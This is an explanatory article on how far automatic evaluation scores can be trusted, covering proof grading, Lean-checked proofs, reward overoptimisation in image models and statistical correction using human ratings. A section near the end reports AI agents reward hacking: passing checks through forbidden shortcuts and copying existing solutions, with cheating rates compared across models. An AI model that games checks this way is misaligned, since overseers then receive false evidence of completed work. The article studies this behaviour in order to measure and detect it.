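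So at least some models passed tasks that the reviewers considered broken. The reviewers may have been too quick to call a task broken, or the models may have guessed the missing details or known the original solution. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

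Wrong rejections and wrong acceptances can partly cancel out in the total, as with GenEval's detector, so a model's score could look about right even if many individual verdicts were wrong.

### Right answers with wrong arguments

Many mathematics benchmarks check only the final answer against a key. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) notes that even the answers in FrontierMath, a collection of expert-level problems, are short numbers or formulas, which are very different from a research proof.

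A short answer can be right for a bad reason. Suppose you put points on a circle and join every pair with a straight line. With one to five points, the lines divide the circle into at most 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions. A model might infer from the first few cases that the number always doubles. It would get full marks on a question about five points, but its rule gives 32 for six points, when the correct number is 31.

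Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, measured how often this kind of thing happens. They collected 5,062 proofs by six models for 1,010 competition problems. Thirteen graders, all of whom had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or come close to selection, marked each proof as correct or incorrect. Two graders marked about a tenth of the proofs, and they agreed on 90.4% of these. If each grader makes mistakes independently at a rate *p*, then

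$$0.904 = (1-p)^2 + p^2$$

which gives an error rate of about 5%.

For 112 of the problems, which came from a benchmark with final answers, the graders looked only at solutions whose final answer was right. o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro had similar final-answer scores, but a large difference appeared when Dekoninck and colleagues also required a valid proof. Gemini's score fell by 8%, while o3's fell by almost 30%, and 59.5% of o3's answers came with a correct proof.

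Incorrect solutions also rarely state that the model is stuck, so readers can't rely on such a statement to spot a failed proof. Only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions included one, and o3 produced all but five of those.

A model grader can check the argument as well as the answer. GPT-5 agreed with the human labels on 89.3% of 292 proofs, almost as often as the human graders agreed with one another. GPT-4.1 agreed on only 61.4%, which is lower than the 64% a grader would get by rejecting every proof, since 36% of the proofs were correct.

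Dekoninck and colleagues had four models grade their own proofs and one another's. Three of them, including o3, graded their own proofs less accurately than those of any other model. For o3, accuracy was 76.9% on its own proofs and between 84.8% and 87.8% on the others. A model that makes a reasoning error in a proof may accept the same error when it grades that proof, much as an image model can miscount the people in its own picture.

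Research mathematics is harder to grade. For *LemmaBench* (2026), expert mathematicians reviewed 44 research-level proofs that a model grader had accepted. Depending on the model that wrote them, 67% to 83% were correct. Those percentages are rough, with only 10 to 20 proofs per model, but if about a quarter of the proofs a grader accepts are wrong, its approval can't settle whether a new theorem is true. *Failure Modes* explains that such errors are hard to see because one false step can ruin a proof even if everything after it follows logically. First Proof, the benchmark it analyses, doesn't use automatic grading, and the mathematicians who wrote the questions mark the answers.

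### Proofs that a program checks step by step

Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. A program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. It doesn't compare the proof with a stored solution, so a new argument passes as easily as a familiar one.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The proof has about 17 million lines, too many for anyone to read in a day. Yet by the next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) had certified it as correct, on four grounds:

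1. *The statement is right.* It was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts had examined it carefully.
2. *The code compiles.* Dozens of people ran it without errors.
3. *The code proves that statement.* Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is exactly the one in Mathlib.
4. *The proof is valid.* Several independently written checkers accepted it.

The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* adds that a proof must use only Lean's standard axioms, its basic assumptions. Otherwise an author could add the theorem itself as an axiom. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, checked the Riemann proof and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that it depends only on the three standard axioms. He also ran a second kernel on the nearly 1.5 million definitions and intermediate results that the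 main theorems need, and it found no errors.

Several checkers are necessary because a kernel is a program and can have bugs. de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, writes that AI agents are very good at finding such bugs, and Lean's developers dealt with some in August 2026. Lean now comes with four additional kernels. One, con-leche, has a machine-checked proof of consistency, which rules out programming mistakes in its checking rules. A bug in the software that runs con-leche could still cause an error, so it also has a version in another programming language, which is unlikely to have the same bug.

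The greater risk is a correct proof of the wrong statement. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) point out that Lean can't tell whether a statement is the one its author meant to prove. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians, gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem. This theorem concerns positive whole numbers and says that

$$a^n + b^n \neq c^n \quad \text{for } n \geq 3$$

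If someone states Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean for all "natural numbers", the statement is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

People would soon notice that mistake, since nobody can prove a false statement. A mistake that makes the statement easier to prove is more dangerous, because the proof then goes through and nothing looks wrong. The code can also prove less than the paper does. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. According to the Xena post, 290 theorems have such code, and in about 38 cases the code doesn't even state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume so.

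The Riemann hypothesis was a good case for this kind of check because its statement is short and was already in a trusted library. Other statements are much harder to formalize. Stating the Hodge conjecture currently takes more than 10,000 lines of Lean on top of Mathlib. In a recent machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the necessary definitions take up about 5,600 lines, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the difficult ones.

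Even a correct proof of the right statement may not help anyone understand why the statement is true. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge released the Riemann proof without a paper to explain it. Rubinstein began writing a guide with help from AI models. By 22 November it had 265 pages, but it still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove outright. The Lean proof covers every step, so the guide's gaps don't weaken it, but they show how far human understanding was behind the check.

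De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a real proof must be something people can share, understand and gain insight from. That is a reasonable account of what mathematicians want from proofs, but the Lean checks settle the separate question of whether the Riemann hypothesis is true.

### When a check defines success

An automatic check is safe when it defines success, but incomplete when it tests only part of what success means. Lean's rules define what counts as a valid formal proof, so any proof that a correct kernel accepts is valid. An answer key also defines success if the goal is only to get the right number, but it provides only partial evidence that a model can reason.

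Software tests sample in two ways. They try only some of the possible inputs, and they look at only some of the qualities that matter. More tests help with the inputs. If a program gives wrong results for a share *e* of inputs, and each of *k* tests uses an input chosen at random, the probability that it passes them all is

$$(1-e)^k$$

A program that fails on 1% of inputs has an 82% chance of passing 20 randomly chosen tests, but less than a 1% chance of passing 500. Fewer may be enough in practice, because a good programmer picks inputs that are likely to cause trouble. But tests like these can't measure how easy the code is to read, however many there are. Similarly, scores based on questions about images miss defects that no question mentions.

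Programmers can sometimes prove that a program meets a formal specification, as the developers of con-leche did, instead of testing it on a sample of inputs. The specification must then be complete. If it requires only that a sorting function return a list in increasing order, a function that always returns an empty list meets it. It must also require that the result contain exactly the same items as the original list.

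## What happens when models are trained to raise such a score?

Training on an automatic score usually raises that score, but the quality of the output may rise less, or fall. In the image studies so far, prompt alignment seems to have improved, but some models lost visual quality, variety or the ability to interpret images, and the reward score did not reflect these losses. Keeping the model close to its starting point prevented much of the damage.

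### Why agreement with people can break down

In reinforcement learning, a model produces many outputs, each gets a number called the reward, and training makes outputs with high rewards more likely. Every output needs a reward, so a score that is easy to compute and repeatable is attractive.

But researchers usually measure a score's agreement with people on pictures from models that were not trained on that score. Training on the score makes high-scoring pictures more common, including both good pictures and pictures that score higher than they should.

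A simple calculation shows the effect. Suppose the quality of a model's pictures follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The score is the quality plus a random error with the same spread. Its correlation with quality is then about 0.71, which is higher than TIFA or VQAScore achieved on single pictures. Now generate *n* pictures and keep the one with the highest score. On average,

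$$\text{score} = \sqrt{2}\,m_n, \qquad \text{quality} = \frac{m_n}{\sqrt{2}}$$

where *m_n* is the average highest value among *n* draws from a standard bell curve. The last column of this table adds a complication, which is that one picture in 1,000 has a strange flaw that gives it a score of 8 although its quality is −2.

| Pictures to choose from | Score of the chosen picture | Its quality | Its quality with the rare flaw |
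|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.41 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | −0.42 |

Without the flaw, the chosen pictures get better, even though half of the rise in the score is error. With the flaw, quality improves for batches of up to 100 pictures and then drops below the starting point, because a batch of 1,000 has a 63% chance of containing a flawed picture, which is almost always chosen. People running a human study beforehand would hardly notice the flaw, since it lowers the correlation only from 0.71 to 0.68.

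Reinforcement learning can be worse than picking from a fixed batch, because once a flawed picture earns a high reward, training makes similar pictures more common in the next batch.

### Training on GenEval and on legible text

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open image generator, on automatic rewards. The generator starts from random noise and turns it into a picture in small steps. Training works like this:

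1. The model draws 24 pictures for one prompt, with extra randomness at each step so that they differ.
2. A program gives each picture a reward *R_i*.
3. The program compares each reward with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

4. Training makes the steps that led to above-average pictures more likely, and the others less likely.

In one run, the reward came from GenEval's detector and rules, with partial credit. A picture of three dogs for a prompt specifying four would get 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. In another run, each prompt specified the words on a sign, and the reward was 1 minus the share of characters that would need correcting. A sign for "LIBRARY" with one wrong letter would get 1 − 1/7, or about 0.86.

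Liu and colleagues also tried a penalty for moving away from the original model. Training then maximises

$$\text{average reward} - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}$$

where *D*_KL measures how much the trained model's steps differ from the steps that the original would take from the same point, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. The table shows the results with and without it. "Reward test" is the score for the skill in training, on prompts that the model had not trained on. The other columns come from DrawBench, a separate set of varied prompts. DeQA rates distortions, Aesthetic Score predicts how attractive a picture is, and the last three are models that predict human preferences. Higher is better throughout.

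| Model | Reward test | DeQA | Aesthetic Score | ImageReward | PickScore | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | GenEval 0.63, text 0.59 | 4.07 | 5.39 | 0.87 | 22.34 | 3.33 |
| GenEval, no penalty | 0.95 | 2.77 | 4.93 | 0.44 | 21.16 | 2.94 |
| GenEval, with penalty | 0.95 | 4.01 | 5.25 | 1.03 | 22.37 | 3.51 |
| Text, no penalty | 0.93 | 3.66 | 5.13 | 0.58 | 21.79 | 3.15 |
| Text, with penalty | 0.92 | 4.06 | 5.32 | 0.95 | 22.44 | 3.42 |

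The two GenEval runs ended with the same GenEval score, so that score didn't show that the model trained without the penalty had lost almost a third of its DeQA rating. With the penalty, the quality ratings fell only slightly and all three preference scores rose. The penalty slowed training, but Liu and colleagues found that it did more than stopping early would have, since the model still reached the same reward.

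The model also improved on tests that were not part of the reward. On T2I-CompBench++, another automatic test, its score for the positions of objects rose from 0.29 to 0.54 and its score for numbers from 0.59 to 0.68. After training on prompts for two to four objects, it got prompts for five or six objects right 48% of the time, up from 13%. Its score for texture, which the reward did not cover, fell slightly, from 0.73 to 0.72.

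A GenEval score of 0.95 is suspiciously high, though. The comparison with human judgements of eight models suggested that GenEval wrongly rejects about 15% of correct pictures. If that rough estimate applied here, a perfect model would score only about 0.85. Training may therefore also have made the pictures easier for the detector to recognise, for example by spacing objects further apart. This could be harmless, or even helpful, but older figures for GenEval's agreement with human judgements may not apply to the trained model.

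All the quality and preference measures in the study are automatic, so nobody has shown with human ratings that the pictures kept their quality. Liu and colleagues also report that the penalty did not fully solve the problem, since some prompts still led to pictures that earned a high reward at the expense of quality.

A third run used PickScore itself as the reward. Without the penalty, the quality ratings did not fall, but the pictures converged on a single style, and different random starting points gave nearly identical results. A score computed on one picture at a time cannot detect this loss of variety. The penalty kept the pictures varied.

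Several later methods build on Flow-GRPO. *Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization* (2025) and *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) address how to divide the credit for a picture among the steps that produced it. *OP-GRPO* (2026) aims to make training more efficient by reusing pictures from earlier versions of the model. The chunk-level paper includes the penalty in its training objective, and the stepwise paper names it as one of two mechanisms that keep this kind of training stable.

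### UniCorn: learning from the model's own marks

A unified multimodal model can supply its own reward. In UniCorn, Han and colleagues had BAGEL write 5,000 prompts, draw eight pictures for each and score each picture from 0 to 10, with written reasons. They then trained the model on its highest-scoring pictures. They also trained it to describe them, to predict its own scores and to turn a low-scoring picture into a better one.

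Picking the best of eight is mild optimisation compared with many rounds of reinforcement learning. In the calculation above, it would raise quality by about one standard deviation, and the rare flaw would appear in fewer than 1% of batches.

The trained model did better on six automatic tests that were not the reward:

| Test | BAGEL | After UniCorn training |
|---|---|---|
| TIIF, short prompts | 71.0 | 74.7 |
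| WISE | 50.0 | 55.0 |
| OneIG | 36.1 | 42.6 |
| CompBench | 82.2 | 88.5 |
| DPG | 84.0 | 86.8 |
| GenEval | 78 | 82 |

Much of the OneIG gain came from drawing text, where the score rose from 24.4 to 46.8. The main results include no human ratings, so they do not show whether people would prefer the new pictures.

Han and colleagues also trained a version on data produced by a much larger outside model, Qwen3-VL-235B. The two versions scored close to each other on the outside tests. The self-trained version was 1 point ahead on WISE, but 0.6 behind on TIIF and 2.3 behind on OneIG. On UniCycle, where a model answers questions about its own pictures, the self-trained version led 46.5 to 40.0. Han and colleagues take this as evidence that learning from its own marks makes a model's drawing and reading work better together. But the self-trained version may also have led because it got better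 at reading its own style.

In another run, Han and colleagues trained BAGEL only on its best pictures, without the descriptions, marks and corrections. Its generation score on TIIF still rose, from 71.0 to 72.3, but its accuracy on MMBench, a test of image understanding, fell from 84.6 to 24.3. A developer who looked only at TIIF would have seen a small improvement and missed that the model could now barely interpret pictures.

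### Ask, Solve, Generate: learning from the model's own answers

In *Ask, Solve, Generate*, Thawkar, Venkatraman and colleagues (2026) also had models mark their own work, starting from 10,000 photographs without captions or labels. The model describes a photograph, writes questions about it and answers them. It then draws new pictures from the description and answers the same questions about each one. This resembles SGU, the describe-and-redraw test, except that the model's own answers about the photograph replace the answer key.

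The reward for a new picture is

$$R = 0.65\,F + 0.20\,C + 0.10\,D - 0.20\,X$$

where *F* measures how well the two sets of answers match, and *C* how well the picture and a new description of it match the original description. *D* rewards variety among the new pictures, and *X* penalises direct contradictions between yes and no. *C* uses fixed similarity measures, including CLIP for some models, so the reward is not always self-contained in the strict sense.

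Thawkar and colleagues also trained the models to answer questions consistently when the instructions changed. GenEval scores, which were not part of the reward, rose by 3 points for each of three models: from 84 to 87 for BLIP3o-8B, from 82 to 85 for BAGEL and from 53 to 56 for VARGPT-v1.1. Without the part of the reward that compares answers, BLIP3o-8B did not improve on GenEval. They report no human ratings of the pictures.

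These gains are small enough to need careful interpretation. Thawkar and colleagues chose their training settings from trial runs with BLIP3o-8B that included GenEval scores, so that model's gain may be slightly inflated. BAGEL and VARGPT-v1.1 are better evidence because they reused those settings. Comparisons between papers are even less reliable. BAGEL starts at 82 here, but in the UniCorn paper it reached 82 only after training.

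Staying close to the original model seems to matter here too. Thawkar and colleagues kept the original models fixed and trained small add-ons, with a penalty for drifting from the originals. When they trained all of BLIP3o-8B's parameters instead, its GenEval score fell from 84 to 83.

### Can a model correct mistakes that it cannot see?

The argument for self-scoring is that models judge pictures better than they make them. Han and colleagues compare this gap to conduction aphasia, a disorder in which people understand speech but struggle to repeat it. If a model draws six frogs when asked for seven, but can count them correctly, its judgement contains information that it did not use when drawing. The Unison results support this argument for BAGEL, which was better at answering questions about existing pictures than at drawing its own.

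Thawkar and colleagues add that a model that reads better should give better rewards. They report that BLIP3o-8B scored 87 on GenEval when trained on both reading and drawing, compared with 86 when trained only on drawing. This one-point difference is weak support for their claim.

The objection is that a model cannot penalise mistakes it fails to detect, such as a miscount it makes both when drawing and when reading. Suppose 20% of a model's pictures are wrong, and it detects four fifths of those mistakes. If training halves the detected mistakes and leaves the others unchanged, the true error rate falls from 20% to 12%, while the rate measured by the model falls from 16% to 8%. The pictures are better, but the model now misses a third of the remaining mistakes, up from a fifth.

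The outcome could also be worse than this. If the model easily misreads some kinds of picture in ways that raise its score, training will make those pictures more common.

Thawkar and colleagues found that models can be as consistent when they are wrong as when they are right, so asking the same question in seven ways does not expose every mistake. They could separate right answers from wrong ones better by measuring how uncertain the model was about each word of its answer. But they use that measure to find useful questions for training the reader, not to reward pictures. They accept that the quality of the reader limits what this kind of training can achieve.

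Self-scoring probably works best for mistakes that a model makes when drawing but easily recognises, such as a missing object. It is less likely to fix errors on hard counting tasks, where BAGEL often failed in both words and pictures. Neither study measured how many shared errors remained after training.

### Agents that pass the check without doing the task

AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a command line, sometimes satisfy an automatic check without doing the task as intended. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, calls this reward hacking. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses the word "cheating" for out-of-scope or forbidden shortcuts, without assuming that the model means to deceive anyone.

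Some models cheat far more often than others. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the company launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The lowest rate among 20 models was 0.8%, for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Rates also varied widely among Google's models, with 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. The highest rate was 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). These rates depend on the scenarios, so they are better for comparing models than for estimating how often agents cheat in everyday work.

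What agents know about the check may matter too. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), 33% of agents cheated in the first round after hearing that work would count as accepted if it passed the visible tests.

A score records only whether the final result passed, so it can't distinguish an honest solution from a shortcut. The record of the run shows the difference because it lists what the agent did at each step. In *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), models passed 41.5% of a set of cybersecurity tasks on average, but an audit of each record found that they had solved only 26.1% without cheating. If the pass rate had been a training reward, the cheating runs would have received the same reward as the honest ones.

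Reading the record requires an outside judge again, with the costs and mistakes that automated scoring was meant to avoid. Efroni warns that both people and model graders can be unreliable at spotting reward hacking, and instead builds tasks in which a program can detect certain kinds of it. This detection is cheap and repeatable, but it can count only the kinds of cheating that the task's designers prepared for.

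## How can a benchmark's makers tell whether its score can be trusted?

A benchmark's makers can first look for ways the score fails, then compare it with human ratings. Running the test without the pictures, changing the reader and planting known defects are easy ways to expose a bad score. Only human ratings of current models' outputs can show that a score is good, and the makers can also use a small random sample of these ratings to correct the score's average.

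### Checks that need few human ratings

The makers should first write down which human judgement they want the score to replace. People may not prefer the picture that best matches the prompt, for example. Ban and colleagues compared 11 image models on their own test of prompt alignment and on a public leaderboard where users vote for the picture they prefer. One model, recraft-v4, came fourth on alignment but 29th on the leaderboard, ahead of only one of the other ten. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings is about 0.65, so a score that follows one of these judgements closely may follow the other poorly.

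The next step is to run the test with blank pictures, and again with pictures made for other prompts, to see how far the score stays above chance. The second run is useful because a reader may refuse to answer about a blank picture but guess about a wrong one. If most of the above-chance score remains, there is no point in paying for human ratings yet.

The makers should then change the model that reads the pictures. If the ranking changes, it depends partly on which model does the reading. Where models score their own pictures, they can read one another's instead, as in the SGU test. The makers should also change the model that writes the questions. When Ban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rewrite the questions that Gemini 3 Pro had written, no image model moved by more than one place, but every score fell by 0.05 to 0.09, while the top two models are only 0.006 apart. The ranking therefore seems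 fairly robust, but the scores mean little unless the makers say which model wrote the questions.

Two readers can miss the same defects, so the makers should also plant some. They can take pictures that people have already approved and remove an object, change a colour or add a finger. The score should fall after each of these changes but stay the same after a harmless one, such as a slight crop. No one has to rate the altered pictures, because the makers know what they changed.

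A benchmark's makers should report the results for each type of defect, since an average can hide a complete failure on one type. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) gives an example from a different field, in which three model graders rated how much harm AI agents did when attackers manipulated them. Each grader matched the reference rating in more than 85% of cases, but all three rated every case in the most severe category, level 6, as level 4. They detected the worst single action but not that a later step had made it worse.

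Deliberately changing an input is an informative test of a grader only if the right response is clear beforehand. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) tested graders on whether entries in different databases refer to the same thing. Changing only the visible label moved the grader's score by more than 2 points in 53% to 99% of pairs. Such a large shift could be bias or, as the paper points out, a good grader correctly detecting that the new label was wrong.

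### Comparing the score with people

The human ratings should include pictures from the newest and strongest models, because a score that agrees with people on older models' pictures may not agree with them on newer ones, as Kamath and colleagues found with GenEval. The makers should choose the pictures at random and hide the model's name and the automatic score from the raters.

They should then report agreement for single pictures and for whole models, and break it down further. Li and colleagues report UniEval's correlation with each of three annotators, the highest being 0.777, and its correlation for each image model. *IMUG-Bench* reports correlations for five models and for each class of task, and the average for every model and every class is above 0.72. Without such a breakdown, a high correlation may only show that the score separates good models from bad ones.

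Each correlation also needs a margin of error. For a correlation *r* over *n* items, an approximate 95% interval is

$$\tanh\left(\operatorname{artanh}(r) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right)$$

A correlation of 0.828 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.75 to 0.88 if it comes from 100 pictures, and 0.67 to 0.92 if it comes from 30. System-level correlations, which are calculated across models, are much less certain. A correlation of 0.9 over five models has an interval of 0.09 to 0.99.

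Automatic scores are not interchangeable with human ratings, even when the two correlate highly and the correlation is measured precisely. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated studies that compare systems using a model grader. For ratings on a scale, the risk of finding a difference that did not exist was highest when agreement with people was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers often call "almost perfect". For yes/no verdicts, a grader whose agreement with people (kappa) was 0.81 could still produce false findings 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. This is probably because a grader can agree well with people and still slightly favour one system. When the grader is otherwise precise, little noise hides this bias, so it looks like a real difference.

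The makers should repeat the comparison when strong new models appear, when they change the reader, or when developers start training on the score. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) study the same problem for models trained specifically to grade, in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*. Repeating a human study is difficult, though, and *EuroExec* (2026), a test of AI on business decisions, warns that adding new models gets harder as its organisers lose access to the original experts. New raters may also be stricter or more lenient, so they should rate some of the old outputs too.

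### Correcting a score with a small human sample

Suppose an automatic score averages 0.80 over 10,000 pictures, and people rate a random 100 of them on the same scale. On those 100, the automatic score averages 0.82 and the human ratings average 0.72, so the automatic score is about 0.10 too high. Subtracting this from 0.80 gives an estimate of 0.70 for the average human rating across all 10,000.

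The human ratings alone would have given 0.72. But the automatic scores show that the sample was slightly better than the whole set (0.82 against 0.80), and the correction adjusts for this difference.

This method is called prediction-powered inference, and Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced it under that name in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). It builds on much older methods from survey sampling. A more general version is

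$$\hat{\mu} = \bar{y} + \lambda\,(\bar{g}_{\text{all}} - \bar{g}_{\text{sample}})$$

where *ȳ* is the average human rating in the sample, and the two *ḡ* are the average automatic scores for all pictures and for the sample. The weight *λ* determines how much the automatic score counts. With *λ* = 1 this is the calculation above, and with *λ* = 0 it ignores the automatic score.

Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang had already worked out the best weight in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (2018). They used control variates, a technique that reduces the noise in one quantity with the help of a related quantity whose average is known. If there are *n* human ratings and so many automatic scores that their average is practically exact, the variance of the estimate is

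$$\frac{\sigma^2 - 2\lambda\,\text{Cov}(y,g) + \lambda^2\sigma_g^2}{n}$$

where *σ*² is the variance of the human ratings and *σ_g*² that of the automatic scores. This is smallest when *λ* = Cov(*y*, *g*)/*σ_g*², which gives

$$\text{variance} = \frac{\sigma^2(1-\rho^2)}{n}$$

Here *ρ* is the correlation between ratings and scores on single items. The mean of *n* human ratings alone has a variance of *σ*²/*n*, so *n* ratings with the correction are as precise as *n*/(1 − *ρ*²) ratings without it.

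The choice of weight matters when the score correlates weakly with human ratings. If ratings and scores have the same spread, a weight of *λ* = 1 makes the estimate worse than one based on human ratings alone whenever *ρ* is below 0.5. A later version of prediction-powered inference, *PPI++* (2023), therefore estimates the weight from the data.

For UmniBench, Liu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.828 per case. With the correction, 100 ratings would do the work of

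$$\frac{100}{1-0.828^2} \approx 318$$

With a correlation of 0.3, they would do the work of only about 110.

These figures assume an almost unlimited supply of automatic scores. For *N* scores, Arawjo gives the formula

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1-\rho^2\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)}$$

UmniBench has 533 cases, so 100 ratings would do the work of about 226. The table applies both formulas to other correlations, treating TIFA's Spearman correlation as if it were a Pearson one:

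| Correlation with human ratings | Example | Value of 100 ratings, unlimited scores | Value of 100 ratings, 533 scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | A weak score | 110 | 108 |
| 0.47 | VQAScore on GenAI-Bench | 128 | 122 |
| 0.60 | TIFA with its best reader | 156 | 141 |
| 0.828 | UmniBench | 318 | 226 |

Each human rating in the UmniBench study was the average of three people's ratings, so 100 such averages would take 300 judgements. Correcting one model's score depends on the correlation among that model's own pictures, which may be lower than the overall correlation in the study.

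Chaganty and colleagues achieved much smaller savings. On automatic summaries and answers to questions, the method reduced the cost of human rating by only 7% to 13%. For one question-answering system, the correlation between the metric and human ratings was just 0.31 at item level, although the two agreed well at system level.

Disagreement among raters was part of the problem. Let *γ* be the variance due to raters' noise divided by the variance in true quality, and let *ρ*₀ be the score's correlation with true quality. The number of ratings needed then falls by a factor of

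$$\frac{1+\gamma}{1-\rho_0^2+\gamma}$$

For overall ratings of summaries, *γ* was 1.00, so even a perfect automatic score could at most have halved the number of ratings needed. When people corrected each summary instead, and the amount of editing served as the measure, *γ* fell to 0.36. But correcting summaries raised the price of each from about $0.15 to $0.40 and measured something slightly different.

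### How many ratings are enough?

Benchmark makers can also use these formulas for planning. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) starts from the number of ratings that a purely human study would need. If that number is 200 and *ρ*² is 0.7, 65 human ratings are enough with 2,000 automatic scores. Adding more automatic scores helps less and less, because at least 200 × (1 − 0.7) = 60 human ratings are always needed.

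If a pilot study overestimates the correlation, a team may collect too few ratings. For example, one that expects a correlation of 0.828 might collect 100 ratings, hoping for the precision of 318 ratings. If the true correlation is 0.3, it gets the precision of only 110. Kim advises planning with a deliberately low estimate of the correlation.

It also helps to collect more ratings where the automatic score is less reliable. In one of Kim's examples, *ρ*² is 0.8 for half of the items and 0.3 for the other half. Reaching the precision of 200 ratings takes 33 from the first half and 61 from the second, or 94 in total. Sampling both halves equally would take about 101. An image benchmark could collect more ratings for actions than for colours.

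Very small samples are risky because they give a poor estimate of the weight *λ*. The *PPI++* paper describes its intervals as always better than those from human ratings alone, but Eyre and Madras (2024), in *Regression for the Mean*, found that the method can do worse when ratings are scarce. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, worked out when this happens. For normally distributed data, and with the same ratings used to estimate both the weight and the average, the method helps only if

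$$\rho > \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-2}}$$

The threshold is 0.28 for 15 ratings and 0.19 for 30. Arawjo recommends at least 30 ratings for each system under comparison.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt show in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (2024) that a grader no more accurate than the model it evaluates can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half, which corresponds to a *ρ*² of 0.5 in the formula above. The reduction in their experiments was even smaller. The limit may not apply to images, because checking a picture can be easier than drawing it, but it is a reason for doubt when a model grades work at the edge of its own ability.

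### When the correction goes wrong

The correction depends on three conditions:

- The rated pictures must come from the same population as the rest, with the same model and the same kinds of prompt.
- The makers must choose them at random. If people rate only the clearest pictures, the correction will miss the errors on the others.
- The makers must not have used the same ratings to improve the reader or its instructions, or the score will look more accurate than it is.

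Under these conditions the method has a good record. *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023), an independent study, found that the method's error rates were as promised, while those of an earlier correction method were not.

A correction based on fresh human ratings of the current model still works after a benchmark drifts. The corrected average remains right, apart from sampling error. The only loss is that the automated score saves fewer ratings, because it correlates less with human judgement. Reusing ratings of an older model, however, can make the corrected score wrong. On GenEval, people accepted 2.4 percentage points fewer of Stable Diffusion 2.1's pictures than the detector did. Applying that correction to Gemini 2.5 Flash Image would lower its score from 75.4 to 73.0, although people accepted 93.1% of its pictures. The margin of error would not reveal the mistake, because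 it too would come from the old ratings.

A different kind of correction uses the reader's error rates, and it also has to be specific to each model. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds these rates into the estimate. In the simplest case, this means rearranging the earlier formula for the expected score *s*, in which *t* and *u* are the reader's rates of reporting present and missing elements, to find the true share *f*:

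$$f = \frac{s-u}{t-u}$$

In the earlier example, models A and B had almost the same score because B's pictures were harder to read. Using A's rates for both models would give B a share of 61%, barely above A's 60%, when B's true share is 70%.

All of these methods correct averages, not the scores of single pictures. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Sheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses human ratings to put an interval around each automatic score. In its basic form, the method measures how far past scores were from the human ratings and makes the interval wide enough to cover, say, 90% of those errors. This works only if the new outputs resemble the ones people rated.

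With GPT-4o mini as the grader, one version of the method gave intervals for the consistency of summaries that averaged 1.15 points wide and contained the human rating 94% of the time. For solutions to mathematics problems, the intervals averaged 3.53 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Intervals that wide may accurately show the uncertainty, but they cover almost the whole scale and so do little to narrow down the human rating.

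A few human ratings can also improve a grader's individual verdicts. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) reports that both its statistical adjustments and ordinary logistic regression, a much simpler method, consistently made verdicts more accurate.

Changes in a grader's behaviour over time remain a gap in this research. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), a study of checking part of a grader's work by hand, assumes that the checked part is representative and that the grader's behaviour stays stable.

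### Choosing how much human review to use

The right amount of human review depends mostly on what a missed failure would cost.

An automatic score is enough on its own when mistakes do little harm and someone is likely to notice them later. A developer comparing this week's version of an image model with last week's can usually accept the risk of a mistake, provided the score has passed the earlier checks and isn't also the training reward. Kim likewise accepts replacing people with a grader when the stakes are low and it is clear what the grader should measure.

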